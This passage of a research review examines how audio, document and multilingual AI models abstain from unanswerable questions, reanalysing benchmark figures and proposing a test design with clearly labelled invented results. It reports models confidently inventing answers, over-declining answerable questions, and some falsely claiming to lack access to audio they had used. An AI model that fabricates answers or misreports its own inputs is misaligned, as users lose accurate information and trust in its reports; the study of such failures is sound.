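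They began with 100 questions about passages read by a speech synthesiser. A language model had written most of the questions, including all 40 unanswerable ones. They then used 376 questions from SQuAD 2.0, 235 of them unanswerable, about passages that 40 people had read aloud. In the table, a false answer is any answer to an unanswerable question:

| System and prompt | False answers, synthesised set | False abstentions, synthesised set | False answers, human set | False abstentions, human set |
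|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, plain | 92.5% | 6.7% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, abstention instruction | 17.5% | 61.7% | 69.8% | 0.7% |
| Cascade, plain | 62.5% | 0.0% | 87.2% | 0.7% |
| Cascade, abstention instruction | 2.5% | 6.7% | 67.7% | 11.3% |

On the synthesised set, the cascade with the abstention instruction declined nearly every unanswerable question and few of the others, while Qwen2-Audio declined most questions of both kinds. On the human set, the cascade's advantage disappeared, and both systems answered more than two-thirds of the unanswerable questions. A tester who used only the synthesised set would miss this and conclude that the recordings contain what a model needs and that Qwen2-Audio fails to reason about it.

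### The same questions about two recordings

The two sets differ in both the voices and the questions, so the researchers also built a set in which only the recording changes. For 26 passages they had both a synthesised and a human version, and they asked the same 214 questions about each. Of these, 126 were unanswerable. With the abstention instruction, the results were:

| | Synthesised recording | Human recording |
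|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, false answers | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| Cascade, false answers | 11.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio, answerable questions right | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Cascade, answerable questions right | 86.4% | 71.6% |

The cascade gave false answers to 72 questions when a person read the passage but not when the synthesiser did, and the reverse was true for 3 questions. Qwen2-Audio gave slightly more false answers with the synthesiser, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10).

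Nesterenko and colleagues conclude that the cascade's early success reflected only how easy synthesised speech is to transcribe, and was not evidence about perception or reasoning. A developer who tests a voice product with synthesised questions or passages, which are much cheaper than human recordings, could therefore badly overestimate how well a cascade abstains.

The second part is overstated. Given the same synthesised recordings and questions, Qwen2-Audio still gave false answers 67 percentage points more often than the cascade. Whisper extracted enough from those recordings for a text model to abstain. Human speech removes the cascade's advantage, but it doesn't explain why Qwen2-Audio does so badly on clear speech.

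The comparison can't settle that either, because the two systems contain different language models. Qwen2.5-7B is newer than the language model inside Qwen2-Audio and may be better at abstaining. The comparison lacks a control in which Qwen2-Audio receives the transcript as text, to see whether it then abstains. This would be similar to the test that replaces a photograph with a written description. Developers can run this check on any model that accepts both text and audio.

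It is also unclear why worse transcripts made the cascade answer more unanswerable questions. Whisper's errors, such as turning "Monterey" into "Ontario" and "Khanbaliq" into "Can Balik", explain why the cascade gave fewer right answers. But a garbled transcript contains less usable information, so one might expect the text model to decline more often. Perhaps the model answers despite a poor match between the question and the transcript because it treats the mismatch as a misspelling. Testing the text model on the original written passages would show how much of the problem comes from transcription.

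Nesterenko and colleagues attribute the fall in Qwen2-Audio's performance between the first two sets to the harder questions in SQuAD 2.0. Harder unanswerable questions could explain why the model gave more false answers, but not why its false abstentions fell from 61.7% to 0.7%. The gap between its correct and false abstention rates in fact grew from about 21 points to about 30.

Something else seems to have gone wrong on the first set. With the plain prompt, Qwen2-Audio correctly answered only 33.3% of that set's questions about plainly stated facts, compared with 90.9% of similar questions about the 26 synthesised passages. The researchers suspect the recordings were too long, because Qwen2-Audio processes only the first 30 seconds and the first set's passages lasted up to 55 seconds. But only one of the 24 answers they could locate came after the 30-second mark. The 17.5% figure is therefore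 not a reliable measure of how well Qwen2-Audio abstains, even on synthesised speech.

Stronger models may lose less when they work from audio instead of a transcript. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) tested whether models responded properly to spoken requests and stayed silent when nobody asked for a response. Replacing the audio with a timestamped transcript improved 21 of 30 configurations. The weakest models gained, while the strongest changed little. Staying silent differs from declining an unanswerable question, but the result suggests that a transcript helps less when a model already processes speech well.

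### Why repeated sampling misses confident inventions

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to a repeated question differ in meaning. It is calculated by grouping the answers by meaning and computing −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the probability. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and 0.69 if half name one city and half name another.

On unanswerable questions, the score can't distinguish a model that repeatedly invents the same answer from one that always abstains. Ten replies that invent the same city have an entropy of zero, and so do ten replies that say the recording doesn't name a city.

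Qwen2-Audio behaved much like this on the human recordings. For 92% of the unanswerable questions, the model either answered in all ten samples or abstained in all ten. Semantic entropy predicted which questions it would answer no better than chance (AUROC 0.506). Nesterenko and colleagues say that the model invented the same answer every time. The entropy result supports this, because varied answers would have had higher entropy than abstentions, and semantic entropy would then have predicted which questions the model answered. The 92% figure alone doesn't prove it, because ten different invented answers would also count as answering every time.

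A probe did better, scoring 0.773. It used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict how many of the ten replies would contain an invented answer. The best result came from layer 16. When the probe used activations averaged over the audio part of the prompt, it never scored above 0.57, so the useful information seems to arise when the model combines the question with the recording.

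Anyone who repeats this should keep all the questions about a passage in either the training data or the test data. When questions about the same passage appeared in both, the probe scored close to 1.0 because they share the same audio.

The score of 0.773 is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.671 to 0.863, and only 25 of the test questions counted as ones the model didn't answer. It is also the best score from sixteen combinations of layer and averaging method. The researchers trained and tested the probe only on unanswerable questions, so they don't know how it would treat answerable ones. A product that declined whenever the probe predicted a made-up answer might also decline many questions it could have answered.

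Repeated sampling can still be useful for other audio questions. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) compared five uncertainty measures on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni and on Audio Flamingo 3, again with ten samples per question. On ordinary audio questions, semantic entropy and a version of it for multiple-choice answers were the most consistent. On unanswerable questions and tests of invented sounds, the best measure varied with the model and the test.

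One alternative is P(True), where the model judges whether the audio supports its own answer and the software reads the model's probability for "true". P(True) did best for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on a set of unanswerable audio questions. It is worth trying first because it needs one extra call instead of ten samples.

### Training on one kind of audio and testing on another

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model*, directly tested whether a trained habit of abstaining transfers between kinds of audio. They used IDK fine-tuning on Qwen2-Audio with questions about speech, music or environmental sound, then tested each version on the other two kinds. The test concerns questions whose answers the model does not know, and it does not cover transfer from text to audio.

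The questions came from MMAU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 1,000 publicly available test questions divided almost equally among speech, music and sound. The researchers kept the original answer to a question only if the model got it right all five times. A looser rule would have changed few labels, because the model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to only 13% of the questions.

Qwen2-Audio never abstained on this test before training, but it did afterwards under the same prompt, which didn't mention "I don't know". The experiment compares the model before and after training, which studies of transfer between languages don't do, but it has no control model fine-tuned without the "I don't know" labels.

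### How the Reliability Gain Index works

To compare methods, Ma and colleagues introduced the Reliability Gain Index. It has two ingredients:

- Conservativeness is the share of originally right answers that are no longer right.
- Humbleness is the share of originally wrong answers that are no longer wrong.

The index is log<sub>10</sub>(humbleness / conservativeness). It is positive if a method removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and zero if the two shares are equal. A method that replaced a random tenth of all answers with "I don't know" would score log<sub>10</sub>(0.1 / 0.1) = 0.

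The printed figures don't follow this definition, as the totals for one of the paper's simpler methods show. In that method, called IDK prompting, the prompt tells the model to output "IDK" if it doesn't know the answer. The totals for 1,000 questions were:

| | Right | Wrong | "IDK" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 556 | 444 | 0 |
| IDK prompting | 521 | 329 | 150 |

The number of wrong answers fell by 115, so at least 115 of the original 444 were no longer wrong. Humbleness must therefore be at least 115 / 444, or 25.9%, but the paper gives 19.0%. The figures make sense if they are shares of all 1,000 questions, which would mean that 190 wrong answers and 131 right answers changed:

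| | As printed | By the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Conservativeness | 13.1% | 131 / 556 = 23.6% |
| Humbleness | 19.0% | 190 / 444 = 42.8% |
| Index | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The right-hand column was recalculated from the published totals and does not appear in the paper. It makes the method look better than the paper's index does, because the model started with fewer wrong answers than right ones.

Another weakness of the index is that it counts every changed answer, not only abstentions. The same totals imply that, of the 190 wrong answers that changed, 96 became right and 94 became "IDK". Of the 131 right answers that changed, 75 became wrong and 56 became "IDK". The prompt's correct abstention rate was therefore 94 / 444, or 21.2%, and its false abstention rate was 56 / 556, or 10.1%.

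### How much abstention transferred

The next table shows the same recalculation for the fine-tuned models. The conservativeness, humbleness and printed index come from the paper's appendix, and the last three columns are recalculated. Multiplying the printed percentages by the number of questions always gives a whole number, which supports reading the percentages as shares of all questions.

| Trained on → tested on | Conservativeness | Humbleness | Printed index | Recalculated index | Correct abstention rate | False abstention rate |
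|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound → music | 15.57% | 23.95% | 0.19 | 0.28 | 37.3% | 17.4% |
| Sound → speech | 12.31% | 21.02% | 0.23 | 0.25 | 21.3% | 8.3% |
| Music → sound | 6.31% | 14.41% | 0.36 | 0.55 | 16.2% | 2.5% |
| Music → speech | 10.81% | 15.32% | 0.15 | 0.16 | 17.1% | 9.5% |
| Speech → sound | 7.51% | 16.82% | 0.35 | 0.54 | 24.6% | 4.4% |
| Speech → music | 9.88% | 18.26% | 0.27 | 0.36 | 16.7% | 8.7% |

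The index and the gap between the two abstention rates are positive for all six pairs. The models were 1.8 to 6.6 times as likely to decline a question they had originally got wrong as one they had got right. The direction of these results supports Ma and colleagues' view that abstention is a "meta ability" that a model can learn from one kind of audio and apply to another.

The effect is modest, as the models still answered 63% to 84% of the questions they should have declined. The model trained on speech declined 57% of speech questions but only about 12% of the others. Part of that difference probably comes from memorization, because the speech questions in the test seem to be the ones it trained on.

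Across the six pairs, the correct abstention rate was 22.2% and the false abstention rate was 8.3%. IDK prompting had similar rates of 21.2% and 10.1% without any training, so it is worth trying before collecting training data for another kind of audio.

Speech may be an exception. With IDK prompting, the model declined 15.9% of the speech questions it had got wrong and 13.0% of those it had got right, so it was barely selective. After training on environmental sound, it declined 21.3% and 8.3%, respectively. Each rate is based on about 165 questions, so the difference may not hold up in a larger test.

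Having the model do some of the work in text also improved speech results. In the researchers' "task agent", the model first identified the kind of audio, then transcribed the speech or described the sound, and then answered with that text in its prompt. For speech, this gave a correct abstention rate of 18.3% and a false abstention rate of 8.9%.

The effect of prompting also depends heavily on the model. With the same IDK prompt, Qwen-Audio-Chat declined to answer 0.7% of the questions, while SALMONN, another open audio model, declined 70.2%. SALMONN's correct answers fell from 43.6% to 18.3% of all questions.

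Speech, music and sound differ a great deal, but in this experiment they all passed through the same audio encoder, and all the questions were multiple-choice. Going from text training to audio questions is a bigger change than going from one type of audio to another. Researchers could also use MMAU to test that change, by training on text questions instead.

### Questions that don't require listening

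*AQUA-Bench* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) adapts the three kinds of unsolvable image problem to audio. For a recording of a barking dog, the model might be asked to name the animal when "dog" isn't among the options, to name the animal when the options are "happy" and "sad", or to say what colour the dog is. In each case the right choice is "none of the above" or "unanswerable".

They scored each model only on recordings where it had got the original question right, so a failure to recognise the sound can't explain a low score. The results for animal sounds include a version in which the model first reasoned step by step about whether the question had an answer:

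| Model | Original question | Right option missing | Options don't fit | Sound can't answer the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.4% | 20.5% | 83.6% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, step by step | – | 59.1% | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, step by step | – | 31.9% | 35.8% | 35.1% |
| BALSa-MA | 96.4% | 74.9% | 90.2% | 79.5% |
| BALSa-MA, step by step | – | 96.9% | 97.8% | 88.9% |
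| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 55.3% | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 86.1% | 51.0% | 86.1% | 80.0% |

Most of these models did much better when the answer options didn't fit the question or when the answer couldn't be heard in the recording. But a model can spot both problems without using the recording. For example, it can know from the text alone that "happy" is not an animal, or that no recording reveals a dog's colour. High scores here suggest that a model that can abstain in text can still do so when the prompt also contains audio.

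Questions with the right option missing are different, because the model has to identify the sound before it can tell that none of the options is correct. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised nearly all the animals, yet usually picked a wrong animal when the right one wasn't listed. GPT-4o Audio scored 51.0% on this task for animals, 29.4% for human sounds such as coughs and laughter, and 7.6% for musical instruments.

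Step-by-step reasoning helped all three models that Kuan and Lee tried it with, so by default these models weren't using all of their ability to spot the problem. The best of the three, BALSa-MA, is Kuan and Lee's own model. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the benchmark doesn't include a false abstention rate, and its results for the step-by-step versions reuse the ordinary models' scores on the original questions.

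*AQUA-Bench* includes questions adapted from MMAU, about a third of which concern speech, though these are multiple-choice. Nesterenko and colleagues set the benchmark aside because they mistakenly believed it contained no speech.

### When noise covers the answer

In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether audio models ask a speaker to repeat a missed word, as people often do. They used white noise to cover the part of a recording that contained the answer to a question, so that a speaker might say "I like", then a burst of noise, then "the most". As a control, they covered an unimportant word such as "the" instead, so the question could still be answered.

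They used 1,000 questions about short conversations and 1,000 about longer, less clear recordings. A reply that identified the missing information and asked for it scored 1, a general refusal such as "I don't know" scored 0.5, and anything else scored 0:

| Model | Short: answerable questions right | Short: score when the answer is covered | Long: answerable questions right | Long: score when the answer is covered |
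|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5% | 63.0 | 65.7% | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 25.4 | 43.8% | 36.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2% | 6.2 | 40.6% | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3% | 1.0 | 53.5% | 5.4 |

These scores only set limits on the abstention rates. A model's abstention rate is at most twice its score, which would happen if every abstention was a general refusal. Gemini 2.5 abstained on at least 63% of the unanswerable questions about short conversations, but on at most 22.4% of those about long recordings. Qwen2.5-Omni abstained on at most 2% of the questions about short conversations.

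The models seem to fill short gaps from context. In one example, a speaker mentions liking Miami and asks which city the other person likes most. Noise covers "Boston" in the reply, and the models named other cities. Most models did better when the burst of noise around the answer was longer, so testers should try bursts of several lengths, because long bursts alone would make a model look more reliable than it is.

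Telling the models to transcribe the recording before answering had small and inconsistent effects, so it is not a reliable way to get the benefits of a cascade without building one. If a model fills in the missing part while transcribing, the transcript no longer shows that anything was missing.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HalluAudio*, took this further, using recordings with no intelligible speech at all. The benchmark has 5,720 questions, of which 192 ask what the speaker says in such a recording. Another 172 ask what a man or woman says when the recording has no such speaker. Some of the scores were:

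| Model | No intelligible speech | No such speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Omni2 | 99.93% | 12.94% |
| Kimi-Audio | 8.40% | 82.57% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 6.04% | 3.51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14% | 7.56% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.00% | 18.97% |

Ten of the eleven models scored below 9% on the recordings without speech. Given one such clip, GPT-4o Audio produced a sentence about rising tuition costs, and another model wrote "Thank you for watching!", which appears to come from video subtitles in its training data.

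Llama-Omni2's near-perfect score may not mean it recognised the noise. In the published example, it replied that it had no access to the recording, which it could say in response to any question. Zhao and colleagues mark neither that reply nor Kimi-Audio's "I don't know" as correct in the example, so it is unclear which abstentions counted towards the scores.

Models also declined questions that could be answered from the recordings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2-Audio did so most often. When asked whether two voices overlapped, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that it had no access to audio files, although it had invented a sentence for the clip without speech.

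Adding other inputs doesn't solve the problem. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tested ten models that accept several kinds of input at once, and corrupted some of the inputs. The models rarely abstained in proportion to how much evidence people judged to be left. Step-by-step prompting brought most models' abstentions closer to human judgement, but made their probabilities more overconfident. A prompt that improves a model's written replies could therefore worsen a system that withholds answers below a confidence threshold.

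### Music and the silent recording

*MISHAP-Bench* (2026) compared audio models on speech, music and other sounds. Every model accepted false premises most often in music, and most models also abstained least there. Qwen2.5-Omni and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash made things up least often overall, but each still did so in more than 30% of its responses.

Part of the reason for Qwen2.5-Omni's low rate is that it declined about three-quarters of the benchmark's knowledge questions about speech and other sounds.

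A model can also decline to answer music questions when its confidence falls below a threshold. In *Knowing When Not to Answer: Pseudo-Ensembles for Abstention in Music Audio-Language Models*, Maheshwari and Raina (2026) tried to improve the confidence score of TinyMU, a small music model with 229 million parameters. They asked it each of 1,187 multiple-choice questions four times, with the options in different orders, and averaged the probabilities for each answer. Accuracy rose from 55.7% to 59.2%.

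The study evaluated the confidence score with an error-retention curve, which plots the error rate among the remaining questions as those with the least certain answers are removed. A smaller area under the curve means fewer errors for the same number of answers. Shuffling the options reduced the area from 0.293 to 0.261.

Nearly all of that improvement seems to come from higher accuracy, not from a better sense of which answers are wrong. If e is the error rate, a random ranking gives an area of e and a perfect ranking gives e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e):

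| | Random ranking | Perfect ranking | Actual area | Share of the possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 0.443 | 0.117 | 0.293 | 46% |
| Four orders | 0.408 | 0.098 | 0.261 | 47% |

The top row of this recalculation assumes that the researchers scored the single pass on its own errors. If so, shuffling is an easy way to get more correct answers from TinyMU, but it hardly helps the model decline the right questions.

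The researchers also replaced the music with silence, and TinyMU still chose the expected answer 50.7% of the time. Guessing would score 25%, so the model could work out many of the answers from the wording alone. The model had to choose an option in this experiment, but developers could also use silence as a simple test of abstention. They could allow the model to abstain and ask it the same question about a real recording and a silent one of the same length. Questions that the model answers equally confidently in both cases are poor controls for an audio test, because it may not be using the recording.

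## Unanswerable questions about documents, and about images and speech in other languages

If someone asks how many people a company employs in Spain and its annual report doesn't give the number, a model reading the report should say so. A model that abstains well in text may not abstain as well here, even though a report is mostly text, because the answer can be unavailable for several reasons. It may be absent from the report, on a page that the model didn't receive, in a chart that text extraction skips, or in a line that text recognition garbled.

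Documents also contain plenty of plausible wrong answers. If a report lacks the headcount a question asks for but gives headcounts for France and Italy, a model may return one of those. *Capability-Routed Visual Retrieval and Evidence Threading for Long-Context Document Question Answering* (2026) lists this as a recurring error of its system, which answered unanswerable questions when a similar table looked sufficient.

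### Where the questions come from

*Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023) introduced a set of more than 40,000 questions about multi-page documents. It includes unanswerable questions, which its creators said no earlier set had.

MMLongBench-Doc, from 2024, is now a standard test. Its current release has 1,091 questions about 135 PDFs averaging 48 pages, and 244 of the questions are labeled unanswerable. Some of these labels are wrong. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) found one such question that asks how many survey respondents went online more than twice a month. Adding three of the survey's categories gives the answer, 18%.

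Other researchers turn answerable questions into unanswerable ones. Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents*, started with questions such as which holidays in 2009 had the most road deaths. They replaced details in the questions with others from the same document, so that this one asked about a "timeframe" in 2011. The document doesn't answer the new question, even though it still sounds like a question about that document.

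Napolitano and colleagues made 2,176 altered questions by swapping details, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check them against every page. Only 593 passed as unanswerable, so swapping a detail usually isn't enough to make a question unanswerable. Human reviewers confirmed about 97% of the judgements they checked. The test includes no answerable questions for comparison.

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer: Evaluating Abstention in Multimodal Reasoning Systems*, included controls. They altered questions and pages from MMLongBench-Doc to make 689 unanswerable items, alongside 837 answerable ones. Jang (2026) describes another new set, VinQA. Some of its 1,605 test questions are unanswerable, and others need long answers drawn from several documents.

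### How often models abstain

Madhusudhan and colleagues tested three models from 2025. The plain prompt left them free to abstain, while the stronger one spelled out consequences for wrong answers. The paper gives the correct abstention rates, and the false abstention rates follow from its totals:

| Model | Plain prompt, correct | Plain prompt, false | Stronger prompt, correct | Stronger prompt, false |
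|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 1.7% | 71.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 53.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.6% | 1.0% | 37.9% | 6.9% |

The stronger prompt made all three models much better at choosing when to abstain. The rates with the plain prompt may be slightly too low, because the researchers detected abstentions with a list of phrases.

They also had a second model call check each answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised the correct abstention rate to as much as 95.2%, but it also raised the false abstention rate to about 43%. The gap between the two rates was about 52 points, compared with 62 for the stronger prompt alone.

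How often Claude abstained depended heavily on what was wrong with the evidence. With the stronger prompt and step-by-step reasoning, it abstained on 86.4% of the questions whose evidence the researchers had hidden, 71.4% of those whose evidence they had corrupted, for example by altering numbers, and only 37.6% of those where they had added a contradiction, such as a caption that disagreed with the figure. It is debatable whether some of the questions with corrupted evidence are unanswerable. If an altered number doesn't conflict with anything else in the document, the page still contains an answer, and the model can't detect the change.

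*Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) tested two open models on the original MMLongBench-Doc questions, giving them each page as both text and an image:

| Prompt | Qwen3-VL-8B, correct | Qwen3-VL-8B, false | Gemma-3-12B, correct | Gemma-3-12B, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 45.5% | 6.2% | 43.9% | 6.3% |
| Told to reply "Not answerable" if the evidence lacks the answer | 74.6% | 27.7% | 73.4% | 35.1% |
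| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 85.5% | 19.9% | 70.1% | 32.5% |

For Gemma, the gap between the two rates was about 38 points with every prompt. The instruction only made it decline more often. Qwen's gap grew from 39 points to 47 with the instruction, and to 66 with both the instruction and reasoning. Also telling Qwen not to decline questions it could answer from the evidence made little difference.

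These gaps may be wider than in a product. The models received the exact evidence pages for answerable questions but three pages from a keyword search for unanswerable ones, so a poor match between the question and the pages could have revealed that the question was unanswerable.

Low-resolution pages are even harder. *InSight-doc* (2026) describes a system that zooms in on parts of a page. Its F1 scores on the unanswerable questions in DUDE and MMLongBench-Doc were 69.1 and 74.4, about 25 points higher than those of Qwen3-VL-8B without zooming. F1 alone doesn't show either abstention rate.

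### The same pages as text and as images

The best way to find out whether text abstention survives on documents is to give a model the same pages once as text and once as images. *Locating Failure* did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, but only for answerable questions. The table shows the false abstention rate without any instruction to abstain. "Embedded text" is the text stored in the PDF, and "parsed text" is what a separate recognition model read from the page:

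| Where the answer is | Embedded text | Parsed text | Page image | Parsed text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running text | 23.0% | 11.5% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Chart | 32.6% | 28.1% | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| All questions | 26.3% | 17.2% | 7.1% | 6.2% |

The model seems far more cautious with text than with images, but many of its abstentions are correct because the text it received lacks the answer. For example, one question was how much time a chart showed people spending with family and friends. The parsed text had only a placeholder in place of the chart, and the model abstained. When given the image, it correctly answered 21%. Scanned pages often have no embedded text, so abstaining is correct there too.

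A tester therefore needs separate labels for the text and the image. This could affect many questions. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on both forms. On 19% to 25% of questions, a model was right with one form and wrong with the other.

That study also reports that 36% to 53% of the models' errors on MMLongBench-Doc were answers to unanswerable questions. These figures are hard to use. As shares of errors, they can rise just because a model makes fewer mistakes of other kinds. On a company knowledge base, the judge model also put 5% to 18% of errors in this category, even though every question there was labeled with the kind of evidence that answered it.

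Text recognition errors can also lead a model to give a confident wrong answer instead of abstaining. *Locating Failure* describes a list of 13 place names, numbered 14 to 26, that two recognition programs ran together, which led the model to answer 26. *MathDoc* (2026) tests for such problems earlier, during transcription, by checking whether models mark a question as unrecognisable when they transcribe damaged exam papers. As with noisy speech, if the transcriber fills in missing words, the transcript doesn't show that they were missing.

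A model that checks claims against a scanned document can also be too cautious when it is given only the text extracted from the scan. In *AtomCite* (2026), Gemini accepted 90.4% of supported claims when it had the page image, but at most 72.6% without it.

*Found but Not Read* (Xia, Cheng et al., 2026) measured correct and false abstention rates for Qwen3-VL-2B, which received 16 pages at a time. It compared page images with the same images plus extracted text, not with text alone. Adding text raised the correct abstention rate from 2.9% to 8.6% (roughly 14 more abstentions) and the false abstention rate from 0.1% to 0.8% (roughly 6 more). The improvement in the model's score on unanswerable questions narrowly missed the paper's threshold for statistical significance, and the model still answered more than 90% of those questions.

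Their other experiments suggest why images are difficult. On a separate set of questions, adding recognised text raised accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points, even though the answer was already visible in the page images. Supplying crops of the relevant parts of the page as extra images gave most of the same benefit, but drawing red boxes around those parts on the full pages gave none. The model could read the evidence but often couldn't find it among 16 dense pages. Such a model can't reliably tell a missing answer from one it has overlooked, so training it to abstain may just make it decline more questions, whether or not the pages contain the answer.

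No published study seems to give both abstention rates for text alone and images alone on the same pages.

### More pages and nearby details

Napolitano and colleagues showed 12 models one page at a time. A model got credit for a document only if it replied "No answer" on every page. On the questions from MPDocVQA, an older dataset whose documents averaged about seven pages in this test, o3 was right on 73.8% of pages but only 16.3% of documents. The best model was right on 84.2% of pages and 58.1% of documents.

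The researchers conclude that long documents are more challenging, but this score would fall with length even if every page were equally hard. A model that is right on 90% of pages, with independent errors, would be right on 90% of one-page documents and 0.9⁷, or 48%, of seven-page ones. The score per group of pages also fell when the models read two or three pages at once, which is better evidence. That drop may still be partly due to the method, because if the groups overlap, one misleading page appears in several of them.

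Questions were hardest when the swapped-in detail came from the page being read. For example, a question about road deaths in 2011 is harder to recognize as unanswerable if "2011" appears beside the 2009 figures than if it appears ten pages later. The effect of content type is less clear. On pages from MPDocVQA, o3 scored 46% when the detail was in a table and 61% when it was in running text. On pages from DUDE, it scored 69% for tables and 49% for running text.

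Telling the models that a question might have no answer improved their scores, as did adding recognised text, and doing both worked best. There were no answerable questions as controls, so the effect on false abstention is unknown.

Extra pages also cause errors on answerable questions. In *Locating Failure*, adding 18 related pages to the ones containing the evidence lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 54.4% to 43.2%. The experiment didn't measure abstention.

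Removing a page lowers accuracy more. When the evidence was spread over several pages, leaving out one of them cut accuracy from 39.2% to between 15.9% and 18.5%. Many of those questions could no longer be answered from the pages supplied, so the model should have said so, but the benchmark counts that reply as an error. Anyone testing a product that searches for pages before answering should relabel such questions as unanswerable.

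### A new language and a new modality at once

A Telugu speaker's question about a photo of a Telugu form differs from an English text question in both language and modality. The closest existing test uses photographs. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) translated 500 questions into 34 languages from VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photos, some of which are too blurred or badly framed to answer from. Qwen2-VL had the most consistent results, scoring between 35.4 and 49.0 in the languages other than English, but these overall scores don't show how often it abstained. Models also often replied in English to questions in other languages, so a tester would need to recognise abstentions both in English and in the language of the question.

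*MSA at ImageCLEF 2025 Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) includes an accidental test of unanswerable questions. Some exam questions in a 13-language set referred to missing diagrams, and models made up answers to them. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

For documents, *MInfoVisQA* (2026) has questions about charts and tables in 24 languages. In one part, the chart and the question are in the same language. In another, the question is in English or Chinese and the chart is in a different language. The distinction is useful because a model may understand a Telugu question but be unable to read Telugu print. *MInfoVisQA* excludes questions with known errors or no supporting evidence, which makes sense for measuring accuracy but means the test can't measure correct abstention.

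Speech tests have the same limitation. *VākQA* (2026) contains 2,001 spoken Telugu questions with human translations into English, and compares speech with text and Telugu with English. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) asks models the same questions about Asian cultures in several languages, as text, as speech and with an image, but scores only whether the model picks the correct option. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (Ogunremi, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of spoken questions in 23 languages, on which a cascade beat the open speech models but not all the closed ones. Researchers could adapt all of these tests by adding unanswerable questions.

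No published test seems to report correct and false abstention rates for questions about images, documents or recordings in more than one language, so a developer whose users photograph Telugu forms, for example, would have to measure these rates themselves.

### A two-by-two test

Testing English images and Telugu text separately isn't enough, because changing both the format and the language may weaken a model's ability to say "I don't know" more than the separate results suggest. A small test can check this by asking the same questions with English text, English page images, Telugu text and Telugu page images.

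The tester starts with English pages and has a translator produce Telugu versions with the same layout. The text conditions should use the exact text of each page, since recognition errors would otherwise affect both columns. Answers should appear in running text or simple tables, so that the text and image contain the same information. The answerable control questions should be about the same pages.

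Here are invented results for two imaginary models:

| | English text | English image | Telugu text | Telugu image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, correct abstention rate | 80% | 70% | 65% | 35% |
| Model A, false abstention rate | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Model A, gap | 70 points | 60 points | 50 points | 20 points |
| Model B, correct abstention rate | 80% | 70% | 65% | 85% |
| Model B, false abstention rate | 10% | 10% | 15% | 65% |
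| Model B, gap | 70 points | 60 points | 50 points | 20 points |

For both models, switching from text to images reduces the gap by 10 points in English, and switching from English to Telugu reduces it by 20 points in text. The gap for Telugu images is 20 points, whereas it would be 70 − 10 − 20 = 40 points if the two effects added up. The interaction is the change from text to images in Telugu minus the same change in English: (20 − 50) − (60 − 70) = −20 points.

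The two models have the same interaction, but Model A makes up answers about Telugu pages, while Model B declines most questions about them, including those it should answer. A tester who measured only how often the models correctly declined to answer would conclude that Model B does best on Telugu images.

A fifth condition can help find the cause. The tester gives the model the Telugu image together with its exact text. If the gap returns to about 50 points, the model probably had trouble finding or reading the Telugu print, and better text recognition may fix it. If the gap stays near 20 even with the text, the developer should look at how the model decides to abstain when an image is present.

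Measuring an interaction takes many questions. With 200 unanswerable questions and 200 controls, the 95% margin of error on the interaction above would be about 16 points if the results in the four conditions were independent, so an interaction of −20 would be only just distinguishable from zero. With 800 of each, the margin would be about 8 points. Using the same questions throughout usually narrows the margin, but models tend to get several questions about one page right or wrong together, which can widen it. *Locating Failure* accounts for this by resampling whole documents instead of single questions when it calculates its margins.
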